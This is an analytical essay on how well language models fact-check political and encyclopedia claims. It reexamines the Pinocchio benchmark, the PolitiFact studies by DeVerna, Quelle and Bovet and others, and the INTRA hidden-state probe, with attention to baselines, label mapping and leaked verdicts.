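BERT's mistakes also show how much its answers depend on the wording of the prompt. When the hidden word was the year in "Tim Roth was born in 1961", BERT predicted "London". Wikipedia puts birth years in brackets after the name and uses "was born in" for places, so BERT may well have stored the year, but this sentence was the wrong way to retrieve it. When the hidden word was "country" in "Chile is a country", it predicted "democracy", which is reasonable but didn't match.

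### How Pinocchio works

*Do Large Language Models Know about Facts?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Pinocchio benchmark in October 2023, with 20,713 questions in seven tasks. The dataset's web page, *Pinocchio* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), gives a total of 21,940, but its rows add up to 20,713. The table lists the tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo's results.

| Task | Source of the claims | Questions | Majority baseline | GPT-3.5-Turbo accuracy | GPT-3.5-Turbo macro F1 |
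|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts | FEVER | 3,332 | 33.3 | 53.6 | 53.1 |
| Tables and text | FEVEROUS | 3,944 | 49.5 | 44.8 | 37.8 |
| Deliberately tricky claims | Symmetric, FM2 | 1,736 | 53.1 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| Facts that change | VitaminC | 3,296 | 57.6 | 37.4 | 33.9 |
| Viral claims | PolitiFact | 3,582 | 55.5 | 50.4 | 43.1 |
| Health and science | PubHealth, SciFact | 2,608 | 44.3 | 38.7 | 40.3 |
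| Other languages | X-Fact, CHEF | 2,215 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Ten undergraduates rewrote the claims as questions that could be answered "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure Enough" (not enough information). Hu and colleagues chose questions because earlier work suggested they draw out a model's knowledge better than statements do. Some questions keep the speaker and the year, such as the one about a claim "made by David Perdue in 2015", but the question about gas prices under Obama has neither.

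To check the labels, two of the researchers reviewed 210 questions and judged 92.4 percent of the labels correct. The students also split into two groups and relabelled 200 of each other's questions, agreeing 85.6 percent of the time. If about 8 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect model would still score about 92 percent, so labelling errors can't explain scores near 50 percent.

The paper counts ten models, though its results list eleven. OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA had only learned to continue text. Alpaca, Vicuna, Flan-T5 and ChatGLM had also had training in following instructions. The other three came from OpenAI. Each model saw the questions in four prompt styles:

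- Zero-shot: the instruction and the question.
- Zero-shot with reasoning: the same, plus "Let's think step by step".
- Few-shot: three example questions with their answers.
- Few-shot with reasoning: three examples whose answers include an explanation.

The explanations in the last style are short. In one, the answer is "Yes" because Mogadishu is a city in Somalia and its capital. In another, the answer is "No" because *Savages* was a co-production between the United States and Germany, so it wasn't exclusively a German film. The example for "Not Sure Enough" is a question about whether Don Bradman retired from soccer. The explanation is that Bradman was a cricketer, so the question "is not relevant", though most people who knew that would probably answer "No".

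### Viral claims and encyclopedia claims compared

The next table shows how all the models did on the PolitiFact and FEVER questions in the few-shot style with reasoning.

| Model | PolitiFact accuracy | PolitiFact macro F1 | FEVER accuracy | FEVER macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "No" | 55.5 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 53.7 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 24.1 |
| BLOOM-7B | 5.4 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 13.5 |
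| LLaMA-7B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 38.3 | 33.9 |
| Alpaca-7B | 24.5 | 19.9 | 38.6 | 28.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 49.0 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 47.7 | 42.7 | 49.9 | 45.3 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 48.9 | 34.8 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 31.1 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Text-Davinci-002 | 51.7 | 41.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 51.1 | 47.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.4 | 43.1 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

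The top row is a calculated baseline that always gives the same answer. On the PolitiFact questions, always answering "No" has an F1 of 71.4 on "No" and 0 on the other two answers, for a macro F1 of 23.8. FEVER's 3,332 questions split almost evenly among the three answers, so a constant answer gets 33.3 percent of them right.

No model in any prompt style beat 55.5 percent accuracy on the PolitiFact questions. OPT came closest at 53.7 percent, but its macro F1 of 27.5 suggests that it answered "No" to almost everything. BLOOM, given no examples, had an accuracy of 52.1 percent and a macro F1 of 23.8, the same macro F1 as always answering "No".

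The models may still have known something. A model that tries to pick out the true claims will miss some questions it would have gotten right by always answering "No", and macro F1 is the better measure of whether it succeeds. Guessing at random among the three answers would give a macro F1 of about 31 on the viral claims from PolitiFact and 33 on the encyclopedia claims from FEVER. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 12 points above guessing on the viral claims and 20 points above it on the encyclopedia claims.

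Even the 12-point advantage looks shaky when each answer is scored separately. On the PolitiFact questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo had an F1 of 66.2 on "No", 38.1 on "Yes" and 25.1 on "Not Sure Enough", while guessing would give roughly 42, 30 and 23. Most of its advantage was therefore on "No", where a program that always answered "No" would get 71. Some of the advantage may come only from a tendency to reject claims, which helps on a fact-checker's archive.

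The gap between the two kinds of claim also varies a lot between models. Flan-T5's macro F1 was 20 points lower on viral claims than on FEVER, but for ChatGLM the difference was about one point. Vicuna-7B, a LLaMA model further trained on chatbot conversations that people had shared, did better on viral claims, scoring 41.8 compared with 36.0 on FEVER. OPT also scored higher on viral claims, but that means little for a model so close to always giving the same answer.

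### What the prompt changed

How Hu and colleagues prompted the models made little difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo's macro F1 on viral claims, but a very large difference to that of some weaker models.

| Prompt style | GPT-3.5-Turbo, PolitiFact | GPT-3.5-Turbo, FEVER | Vicuna-7B, PolitiFact | Vicuna-7B, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 42.1 | 50.1 | 30.1 | 35.4 |
| Zero-shot with reasoning | 43.3 | 52.1 | 19.6 | 35.8 |
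| Few-shot | 43.2 | 48.4 | 34.0 | 27.6 |
| Few-shot with reasoning | 43.1 | 53.1 | 41.8 | 36.0 |

Vicuna-7B did better on viral claims than on Wikipedia claims only when the prompt contained examples. Without examples it did worse on viral claims, and much worse when the prompt asked it to think step by step. So I don't think its score of 41.8 is evidence that it knew more about politics than about the topics of the Wikipedia claims.

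GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the PolitiFact questions ranged from 44.8 to 50.4 percent across the four prompt styles, but its macro F1 barely changed. This is most likely because some prompts led it to answer "No" more often.

In the most extreme case, BLOOM's accuracy on viral claims fell from 53.3 percent to 5.4 percent when the examples came with explanations. Always choosing the rarest answer would score 17 percent, so BLOOM was probably not producing usable answers. OPT often repeated the question or produced nothing unless the prompt included examples. For models like these, the scores reflect how well they followed the format at least as much as what they remembered. Hu and colleagues report that asking for reasoning raised the instruction-trained models' scores by an average of 2.1 points and left the other models' scores about the same or worse.

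They also tried more elaborate prompts on 200 questions from each task, 1,400 in all. On the 200 PolitiFact questions the accuracies were:

- One, two, three, six, nine and twelve examples: 43.0, 40.5, 39.5, 42.5, 42.5 and 46.0 percent.
- Longer and more complex explanations in the examples: 39.5 percent.
- Several answers to each question, followed by a majority vote: 43.0 percent.
- Feedback from a second model, followed by a revised answer: 41.5 percent.
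- Statements instead of questions: 40.0 percent.

With 200 questions, the margin of error on each of these figures is about 7 points either way, so the ranking is mostly noise. Hu and colleagues suggest that adding examples starts to help beyond a certain number, but on viral claims their evidence is 13 more correct answers with twelve examples than with three. Two examples in the twelve-example prompt printed in the appendix are paired with answers to other questions. One asks about a film's ratings, and its answer is about the founders of Nike.

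Two of these results are more informative because they show no gain where one would expect it. The longer explanations didn't help, even though they all concerned political claims, by Hillary Clinton, Rush Limbaugh and David Perdue, and so resembled the PolitiFact questions far more than the Mogadishu example does. Rewriting claims as questions, a choice that shaped the whole benchmark, raised macro F1 by 2.3 points across the 1,400 questions but made no real difference on the PolitiFact ones, where the score was 38.1 for questions and 37.9 for statements.

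### Were the models just out of date?

Hu and colleagues found that models scored an average of 6.4 points lower on viral claims, health and science, and other languages than on the other four tasks. They attributed this to training data that come mostly from general domains and are not up to date.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's knowledge cutoff can explain only a small part of the result on viral claims. The PolitiFact questions come from Misra's file, published in 2022, and *Recon, Answer, Verify* reproduces entries from it that date from March 2007, September 2011 and early 2022. One of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers gives the cutoff as September 2021, so only the last few months of a 15-year archive would have been too new for it. The claims in Pinocchio's own prompts are also old. The gas price claim is from April 2012 and Perdue's is from 2015.

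The other tasks do not fit the explanation well either. GPT-3.5-Turbo had its lowest accuracy on the VitaminC questions, which test whether models keep up with changes to Wikipedia, even though these belong to the four tasks on which models supposedly did better. Within that task, Hu and colleagues found a 1.7-point difference in its macro F1 between outdated and updated facts. They did not split the PolitiFact questions by date, which would have tested the explanation directly.

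The tricky claims also account for much of the 6.4 points. That task has no "Not Sure Enough" questions, so a guess between the two remaining answers is right half the time. In the few-shot style with reasoning, the eleven models averaged 51 percent on it, compared with 42 percent on FEVER, 42 on FEVEROUS, 37 on VitaminC and 40 on PolitiFact. These averages are weak evidence because they ignore the different baselines, but they give no reason to think that viral claims were harder than Wikipedia claims in general. Viral claims were harder than FEVER claims for most of the models.

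It seems more likely that checking viral claims requires skills these models were bad at. On the FEVEROUS questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's macro F1 was 40.9 where the main difficulty was working out which person or thing the claim was about, and 27.9 where it was numerical reasoning. The viral gas price claim, for example, takes numerical reasoning to check. It came from an email by the National Republican Congressional Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the House. Kuffner (2012), in *National Republican Congressional Committee says gas prices have increased*, found the claimed 99 percent increase correct, since the average price had risen from $1.928 a gallon in February 2009 to $3.843 in late March 2012.

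The comparison with earlier presidents was flawed because the committee had used the price at the end of each presidency. For George W. Bush that was January 2009, after the price had collapsed. From the start of his first term to April 2008, it had risen 139 percent. Kuffner also asked an oil analyst how much control a president has over gas prices, and the analyst answered "virtually none". The claim was rated Mostly False, and the expected answer in Pinocchio is "No".

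In the paper's illustration of the feedback method, the first answer to this question is "Not Sure Enough", and the reason given is that answering would require historical price data. That is a sensible reply from anyone without the data, but it is wrong according to the answer key.

### What "Not Sure Enough" means for a PolitiFact claim

PolitiFact has no rating that means "not enough information", yet 609 of the PolitiFact questions have that answer. Hu and colleagues do not explain where these came from. Several things suggest that they are the claims PolitiFact rated Half True, but this is my inference.

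The proportions match closely. *Recon, Answer, Verify* counts the ratings in Misra's file after removing entries with broken links:

| Ratings in Misra's file | Share of 21,102 claims | Answer in Pinocchio | Share of 3,582 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, Mostly True | 27.4 percent | Yes | 27.5 percent |
| Half True | 17.0 percent | Not Sure Enough | 17.0 percent |
| Mostly False, False, Pants on Fire | 55.6 percent | No | 55.5 percent |

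Individual claims also fit the table. The few-shot prompt uses Perdue's statement that the Fair Tax, a proposed national sales tax, would encourage innovation and investment, and labels it "Not Sure Enough". Hunt (2015), in *Fair Tax claim ignores contradictory economic models*, rated that statement Half True. The gas price claim was rated Mostly False and became "No". Another of the twelve examples is about whether the activist Nathan Phillips falsely claimed to be a Vietnam veteran. Its explanation includes Phillips's years in the Marine Corps Reserve and a statement that Phillips never deployed to Vietnam, but the label is "Not Sure Enough". Since the explanation lacks no information, the label makes sense only as a verdict between yes and no.

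The six-label test is the other piece of evidence. Hu and colleagues had the PolitiFact questions labelled again, following Misra's categories, as "factual", "mostly factual", "mostly false", "non-factual", "pants-fire" and "not enough information". This is PolitiFact's scale with "not enough information" in place of "Half True". Others had merged the ratings in the same way but kept the name "half-true". *Semantic Representation and Inference for NLP* (2021) grouped 4,604 PolitiFact claims into true, false and "half-true", and one of its three groupings is the same as the one in the table above.

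Ten students judging independently would be unlikely to reproduce all three of Misra's proportions to within a tenth of a point or so, which supports this reading. However, the students supplied labels as they rewrote the claims, and they could have judged for themselves that some claims lacked information. "Not Sure Enough" is a fair answer to the Fair Tax claim, for example, because Hunt wrote in the ruling that nobody can know exactly what would happen until the tax is in force.

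GPT-3.5-Turbo's macro F1 fell from 43.1 with three labels to 19.3 with six. Much of that drop comes from the extra labels alone, because random guessing scores about 31 with three labels and would score about 16 with six, if the ratings are spread as in the PolitiFact sample that DeVerna and colleagues used. The model's F1 was 43.0 on non-factual claims, 24.8 on factual ones, between 12 and 17 on "mostly factual", "mostly false" and "pants-fire", and 2.8 on "not enough information". A model that applies this last label literally will choose it when it lacks the information to judge a claim, which has little to do with whether the claim is half true.

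If the inference is right, the three-label score has the same flaw. A model that knew every PolitiFact verdict but never answered "Not Sure Enough" for a half-true claim would get 83 percent of the questions right, but its macro F1 would be only about 60 because its F1 on the third answer would be 0. A model that knew nothing about a half-true claim could answer "Not Sure Enough" and be marked correct. FEVER's third label has its own oddities, as the Bradman example shows, but it does at least mean that the evidence doesn't settle the claim.

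The mislabelling can't be the main reason for the low scores, though. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 50 percent of the PolitiFact questions correctly. Even if it was marked wrong on all 609 mislabelled questions, it must have made mistakes on nearly a third of all the questions besides those.

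## How later models score from memory, with reasoning and with search

On Pinocchio's PolitiFact questions, no model matched as many verdicts as a program that always answers "No". Later models are larger and were trained on more recent text, and some can reason at length or search the web. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 of them on 6,137 PolitiFact claims and compared how well they did from memory, with reasoning, with a search engine, and with summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

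### Fifteen models and six ratings

The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The newest dates from March 2025, so all are now well behind the best available. Nine are standard models, which answer straight away, and four are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first. The other two are versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that search the web. Two of the Google models could also search, so DeVerna and colleagues ran those with and without search. Each model rated every claim in a separate conversation.

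The table gives macro F1 over PolitiFact's six ratings. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Model | Memory only | With search | With six summaries | With search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.25 | – | 0.87 | – |
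| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.25 | – | 0.80 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |

Random guessing would score about 0.16 on these claims. Most of the models scored higher than that from memory, but the two smallest Llama models did not. The worst, Llama 3.2 3B, rated roughly 70 percent of all claims Mostly False and almost never answered True.

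The models look worse when scored by accuracy. Always answering False matches PolitiFact on 31 percent of the claims, and only one of the nine standard models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, beat that from memory, with 32 percent. GPT-4o scored 27 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because they could answer "Not enough information", which always counts as a miss. Even so, 27 percent is a poor result for GPT-4o, one of the most widely used models of its time.

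### What reasoning added

Reasoning could help a model work through a comparison, such as the one between gas prices under different presidents, or recall a relevant fact while writing out its steps. But it cannot supply a figure that the model never stored.

DeVerna and colleagues compared o1 and o3-mini with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reasoning models' scores differed by +0.12, +0.01, +0.06 and −0.03, respectively, an average gain of 0.04. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, gives the average gain as 0.06, but that figure covers only the models that improved.

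These comparisons are rough. o3-mini is a small model, and its gain would be 0.04 instead of 0.01 if compared with GPT-4o mini. The models also differ in more than their ability to reason, so part of o1's lead may come from knowing more. Still, o1 got 42 percent of the ratings exactly right, 15 points more than GPT-4o. It was the only model tested that, working from memory, clearly beat always answering False, so the abstract's claim that "reasoning offers minimal benefits" understates o1's result.

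### The same answers scored on two labels and on six

Earlier researchers had reported much better results from older models. The main reason is the number of labels.

Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, sampled 500 claims for each of PolitiFact's six ratings from Misra's file, which Pinocchio also used. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the statement, the speaker and the date, and asked for one of the six ratings or "uncertain". They scored the same answers in two ways. The strict score requires the exact rating. The lenient score merges Half True and the ratings above it into "true" and the other three into "false", and requires only the correct category of the two. In a second run, the models could also query Google, with the fact-checkers' own pages removed from the results.

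The table averages their accuracy figures over the six ratings.

| Model | Right side, two labels | Exact rating, six labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 percent | 17 percent |
| GPT-3.5, memory only | 64 percent | 25 percent |
| GPT-3.5, with Google | 73 percent | 28 percent |
| GPT-4, memory only | 75 percent | 37 percent |
| GPT-4, with Google | 78 percent | 34 percent |

GPT-4's score from memory halves when it is graded on PolitiFact's exact six-way rating instead of two labels. Some of that drop, as on Pinocchio, comes from the extra labels alone. But GPT-4 also did worse relative to guessing, scoring halfway between guessing and perfect on two labels and only a quarter of the way on six. It usually chose the right one of the two labels but often missed the exact rating. For Pants on Fire claims, it chose the right label 92 percent of the time and the exact rating 29 percent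 of the time. For Half True claims, the figures were 52 and 12 percent.

*Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* shows the same pattern on its 17,856 PolitiFact claims. The researchers changed the question itself, asking Meta's Llama 3 models to choose from five, three or two labels. From memory, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had a macro F1 of 0.31 with five labels, 0.52 with three and 0.72 with two.

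Even 0.72 is less impressive than it looks. The researchers also trained ModernBERT, a much smaller model, on the claims' wording alone, with no speaker or evidence. It put 64 percent of claims on the correct side, "true" or "false". Always guessing "true" would have been right about 53 percent of the time, so wording alone added about 11 points.

A two-label score is inflated further when most claims have the same label. Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, tested Llama 3 and Mixtral models on 1,050 claims from many fact-checkers, of which about 71 percent were false. The models had high F1 scores on false claims, but always answering "false" would earn 0.83 there. The highest F1 on true claims was lower than the lowest on false claims. RoBERTa, a small 2019 model that the researchers had trained on fact-checked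 claims, beat all the Llama and Mixtral models.

Scoring with two labels is still reasonable, because someone deciding whether to share a post mostly needs to know whether it is closer to true or false. The line between False and Pants on Fire is also more about ridicule than fact. But scoring 75 percent on two labels does not show that a model can do PolitiFact's job.

### What search added

In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, web search raised GPT-4o's macro F1 from 0.26 to 0.76 and GPT-4o mini's by about 0.35. These were by far the largest gains any model made without being given a fact-check.

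However, the models often found a fact-check themselves. GPT-4o's search version included at least one link in 64 percent of its answers, and in 46 percent it linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim. An answer can also draw on an article without linking to it, so the share that used PolitiFact's article may be higher. Finding and reporting an existing verdict is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have checked the claim itself.

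Search did not help Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 0.32 to 0.27 and Flash Thinking's from 0.29 to 0.25, probably because they hardly used the tool. Out of 6,137 answers, Flash included a link in 14 and Flash Thinking in none. *CommunityFact* (2026), a multilingual misinformation benchmark, reports that the later Gemini 2.5 Flash linked to web pages in 99 percent of its answers, with nearly four links in each, while GPT-5-nano did so in 53 percent. A link doesn't prove that an answer is correct, but the finding that search fails to help Gemini probably no longer holds.

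DeVerna and colleagues also found that the GPT models cited PolitiFact most often, and that the Associated Press, CNN, Wikipedia, Snopes and government sites were prominent too. Nearly all the sources had good reliability ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists grade news sites. The sources leaned left overall, even with PolitiFact excluded. The study measured leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans on Twitter shared a site's links, so it describes a site's audience, not the accuracy of its articles. DeVerna and colleagues do not settle whether the lean comes from the models, the search engines, or a link between accuracy and political leaning among news sites.

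Search helps much less when researchers remove fact-checks from the results. In Quelle and Bovet's experiment, search raised GPT-4's score from 75 to 78 percent with two labels and slightly lowered it with six. In a test of Llama 3.3, researchers removed fact-checking sites and any snippet containing words such as "debunk" from the search results. With the remaining results, the model's score rose from 0.72 to 0.75 with two labels and from 0.31 to 0.35 with five. Fontana and colleagues allowed only pages from at least a week before the claim. They conclude that outside information did not improve performance, but elsewhere in the paper they describe some improvement, mostly when the model received a summary of the pages it had found, so the effect was presumably small.

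One of Quelle and Bovet's examples shows how search can mislead. In September 2014 Representative Paul Ryan said that Miller Brewing and Anheuser-Busch were no longer American companies. PolitiFact rated this True because both had foreign parents. The model searched for Miller's current owner and answered False after finding accurate results about a sale that gave Molson Coors full ownership of the brand. That sale took place in 2016, two years after Ryan's statement.

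### What the summaries tested

DeVerna and colleagues got their best results by supplying the evidence themselves. They had GPT-3.5 summarize each PolitiFact article in a paragraph and stored about 24,500 of these summaries in a database. For each claim, they retrieved the three, six or nine summaries with the most similar text and gave them to the model along with the claim. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation.

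With this help, the best standard model, GPT-4o, scored 0.90, and its search version scored 0.92. Scores improved by 233 percent on average, though percentage gains on a score as low as 0.14 are bound to be large. The paper concludes that the models are limited by whether they have the right information, "not how models reason over information."

Each summary, however, ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. The six summaries retrieved for each claim included the right one 98 percent of the time. A program could therefore have matched PolitiFact on about 98 percent of claims by recognizing the right summary and copying its verdict, without weighing any evidence. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact on 86 percent of claims and o1 on 87 percent.

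When the models gave a rating, it was almost always correct. For o1, macro precision was 0.98, which implies that it declined to rate about one claim in ten, even though the answer was nearly always in the prompt. Llama 3.2 3B got only 41 percent right in the same test, so some small models evidently can't look up a verdict among six summaries. For more capable models, the test doesn't show whether a model follows the evidence in a summary or only reads the last line.

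A version with the verdicts removed would have separated the effect of the evidence from the effect of the verdicts. The nearest substitute is the experiments that kept fact-checks out of the search results, which gained only a few points, far below 60. That comparison is too harsh on DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion, because a few Google snippets are much poorer evidence than a paragraph summarizing a reporter's interviews and data. Good evidence without a verdict would produce a gain somewhere in between, but their experiment doesn't show how large.

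The summaries can still be useful because rumours come back, as the claim about Bill Gates and french fries did after Full Fact and Snopes had dealt with it. When fact-checkers have already rated a rumour, a model that finds their article and reports the verdict faithfully gives readers most of what they need. This is a good way to spread existing fact-checks, though it is a narrower achievement than checking claims independently.

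### Wikipedia claims with the right evidence supplied

Researchers can give a model the correct evidence for an encyclopedia claim without also giving it the answer. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in this way. Each model labelled claims as supported or refuted, first from memory and then with the dataset's evidence sentences.

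The claims came from three collections. HOVER's claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, FEVEROUS draws on tables as well as text, and ClimateFEVER is about climate change. The table shows the range of accuracy across the five models.

| Dataset | Claims | Majority baseline (estimated) | Memory only | With the right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER | 4,000 | 50–60 percent | 53–64 percent | 61–65 percent |
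| FEVEROUS | 4,000 | 50–53 percent | 61–64 percent | 76–82 percent |
| ClimateFEVER | 907 | 72 percent | 72–83 percent | 79–85 percent |

The paper doesn't give baselines, so those in the table are estimates from the reported precision and recall. The HOVER baseline is a range because four models' figures imply that about 59 percent of the claims were refuted, while the fifth model's imply about half.

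Bernardelle and colleagues say that the models resolved a substantial portion of claims from memory, with ClimateFEVER the easiest dataset. The baselines make this less clear. Llama-3.1-8B was 72 percent accurate on ClimateFEVER, no better than always giving the more common label. But its macro F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.42 for that strategy, so it was not just repeating one answer. On FEVEROUS, all five models scored about 10 points above the baseline, whatever their size.

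On HOVER, the models got more than a third of the claims wrong even when given the right sentences, and Qwen3-32B gained only one point from having them. Access to the facts does not seem to be enough when a claim requires several steps, at least for open models of this size. Many viral claims require several steps, including the one about gas prices under Obama.

Evidence can make a model less accurate if it is hard to find in the prompt. Bernardelle and colleagues placed the relevant sentences at different points in unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. Accuracy was generally best with the evidence at the start or end. In the worst cases it fell far below accuracy from memory alone. Qwen2.5-7B got 75 percent of ClimateFEVER claims right with no evidence, but between 33 and 44 percent with the evidence four fifths of the way through. A search that returns ten long pages with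 one relevant paragraph creates a similar problem, although search results are at least about the right subject.

### Viral claims and city names side by side

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tests the same models on viral claims and template-based claims in one format. The viral claims come from AVeriTeC and X-Fact. The others are templates filled in from Wikipedia, taken from Cities ("The city of Zürich is in Switzerland"), Companies, and CounterFact ("Johann von Rist works as a poet").

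In the simplest test, the model saw ten worked examples, then had to give a brief reason and answer TRUE or FALSE. In another version, the prompt also included the top five Google snippets for the claim. The scores below are ROC-AUC, where guessing gives 50.

| Model | Condition | AVeriTeC | X-Fact | Cities | Companies | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Memory | 53 | 51 | 96 | 88 | 75 |
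| Phi-4-mini | Snippets | 72 | 73 | 95 | 87 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Memory | 63 | 52 | 99 | 90 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Snippets | 74 | 73 | 98 | 89 | 74 |
| Ministral-8B | Memory | 63 | 57 | 98 | 88 | 75 |
| Ministral-8B | Snippets | 77 | 73 | 98 | 87 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | Memory | 77 | 63 | 99.5 | 92 | 91 |

Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could identify from memory which country a city is in, but it did no better than guessing on viral claims. Snippets helped it a great deal on the viral claims and not at all on the cities. Llama and Ministral show the same pattern less strongly, because they could already judge some AVeriTeC claims from memory.

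Cities are the extreme case, however. CounterFact also comes from Wikipedia, and the three small models scored only 75 on it, so part of the gap between viral claims and cities comes from how well known the facts are. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 91 on CounterFact. On AVeriTeC, it did as well from memory as the best small model did using Google.

These results are hard to compare with viral claims for several reasons. X-Fact contains no English, and on non-English claims the small models refused to answer, or did something similar, in up to 58 percent of cases. Some of their near-50 scores must reflect that rather than ignorance of the facts. The AVeriTeC sample has only 349 claims, so differences of a few points mean little. Vazhentsev and colleagues do not mention removing fact-checkers' pages from the Google results, so some snippets may have given away the verdict.

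But their filtering probably made the viral claims easier to check. They had another model remove any claim that did not state something specific about a single named entity, which eliminated 17 percent of the AVeriTeC claims and 51 percent of the X-Fact claims. The remaining claims are the ones in each collection most like statements in an encyclopedia. A claim like Mike Pence's comparison of abortion laws in three parts of the world would very likely have been removed.

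They also warn that the template sets are "largely saturated". Researchers have designed and tuned truth-detecting methods on them for years, so high scores partly reflect methods built to fit the data. One method scored 99.9 on Cities, the set its designers had introduced, and only 56 on claims about obscure subjects. When all scores on a set fall between 95 and 99, there is also no room to measure whether search helps.

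### Reading a verdict from a model's middle layers

A model may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore propose INTRA (Intrinsic Truthfulness Assessment), which feeds a claim through the model and reads the model's internal state instead of asking for an answer.

A language model processes text in layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them. After each layer, every token of the claim (a word or part of a word) has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. INTRA turns these hidden states into one score in three steps.

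First, it combines the hidden states of all the tokens into one list for each layer. It uses a weighted average, because some tokens matter more than others. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", the last word presumably matters more than "is". If h_i is the hidden state of token i in a given layer, and the claim has N tokens, the weight of that token is

a_i = exp(θ · h_i) / [exp(θ · h_1) + … + exp(θ · h_N)]

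and the list for the whole claim is

h = a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + … + a_N h_N

Here θ is a list of numbers that INTRA learns from examples. The weights are all positive and add up to 1.

Next, it turns each layer's list into a probability that the claim is true:

p = σ(W · h), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

W is another learned list, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Vazhentsev and colleagues chose one of the simplest possible classifiers so that it would not fit quirks of the training examples.

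Finally, it combines the layers. For Llama-3.1-8B these are layers 11 to 22:

INTRA = β_11 q(p_11) + … + β_22 q(p_22) + b

The function q puts the probabilities from different layers on a common scale, since one layer may consistently give higher numbers than another. The β values are the layers' weights, and b is a constant. A higher result means the claim is more likely to be true.

The middle layers are the most informative. With Llama, layers 11 to 22 gave an average ROC-AUC of 78 over nine datasets, compared with 65 for layers 0 to 8, 68 for layers 24 to 32, and 74 for layer 16 alone. On Llama, INTRA matched the average score from asking the model with Google snippets in the prompt, and it took about 0.06 seconds per claim instead of 0.95. Averaged over the three small models, INTRA scored 73, compared with 72 for simply asking them, 78 for asking with snippets, and 84 for asking GPT-4.1.

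INTRA helps little with viral claims. On AVeriTeC, it scored 67 with Llama, 56 with Ministral and 56 with Phi-4-mini. A much simpler method, which uses the probability the model assigns to the claim's exact words, scored 67, 65 and 64. On X-Fact, INTRA scored between 57 and 59, and a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next word did slightly better for all three models.

The training data may explain this. INTRA learned from short factual claims that Vazhentsev and colleagues made by having Llama answer simple questions, such as which sport a person plays. On new claims of that type it scored 84 to 89, about as well as GPT-4.1. It seems to detect something like a match between a claim and a stored fact, and a viral claim often has no single stored fact to match. Training INTRA on fact-checked claims is an obvious next experiment, though it might then learn how rumours are worded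 rather than whether they are true.

### Models from 2026

None of the models compared above is current. The newest with a published score on PolitiFact claims appears to be a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) tested a method for scoring social media posts by having GPT-5.4 estimate how misleading each of 2,159 PolitiFact claims was and counting those above a threshold as false.

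GPT-5.4 recognized 91 percent of the false and Mostly False claims and 66 percent of the true and Mostly True ones, for a macro F1 of 0.73. Guessing would give 50 percent on each, so the model could clearly tell them apart. But only 201 of the claims were true or Mostly True, so always answering "false" would have been right 91 percent of the time, compared with about 89 percent for GPT-5.4. Of the claims it accepted as true, only about 42 percent were true or Mostly True. The researchers derived the threshold from the model's scores for the Mostly False claims in the same data, which may favour the model. The set also contains no Half True claims, on which GPT-4 had done worst.

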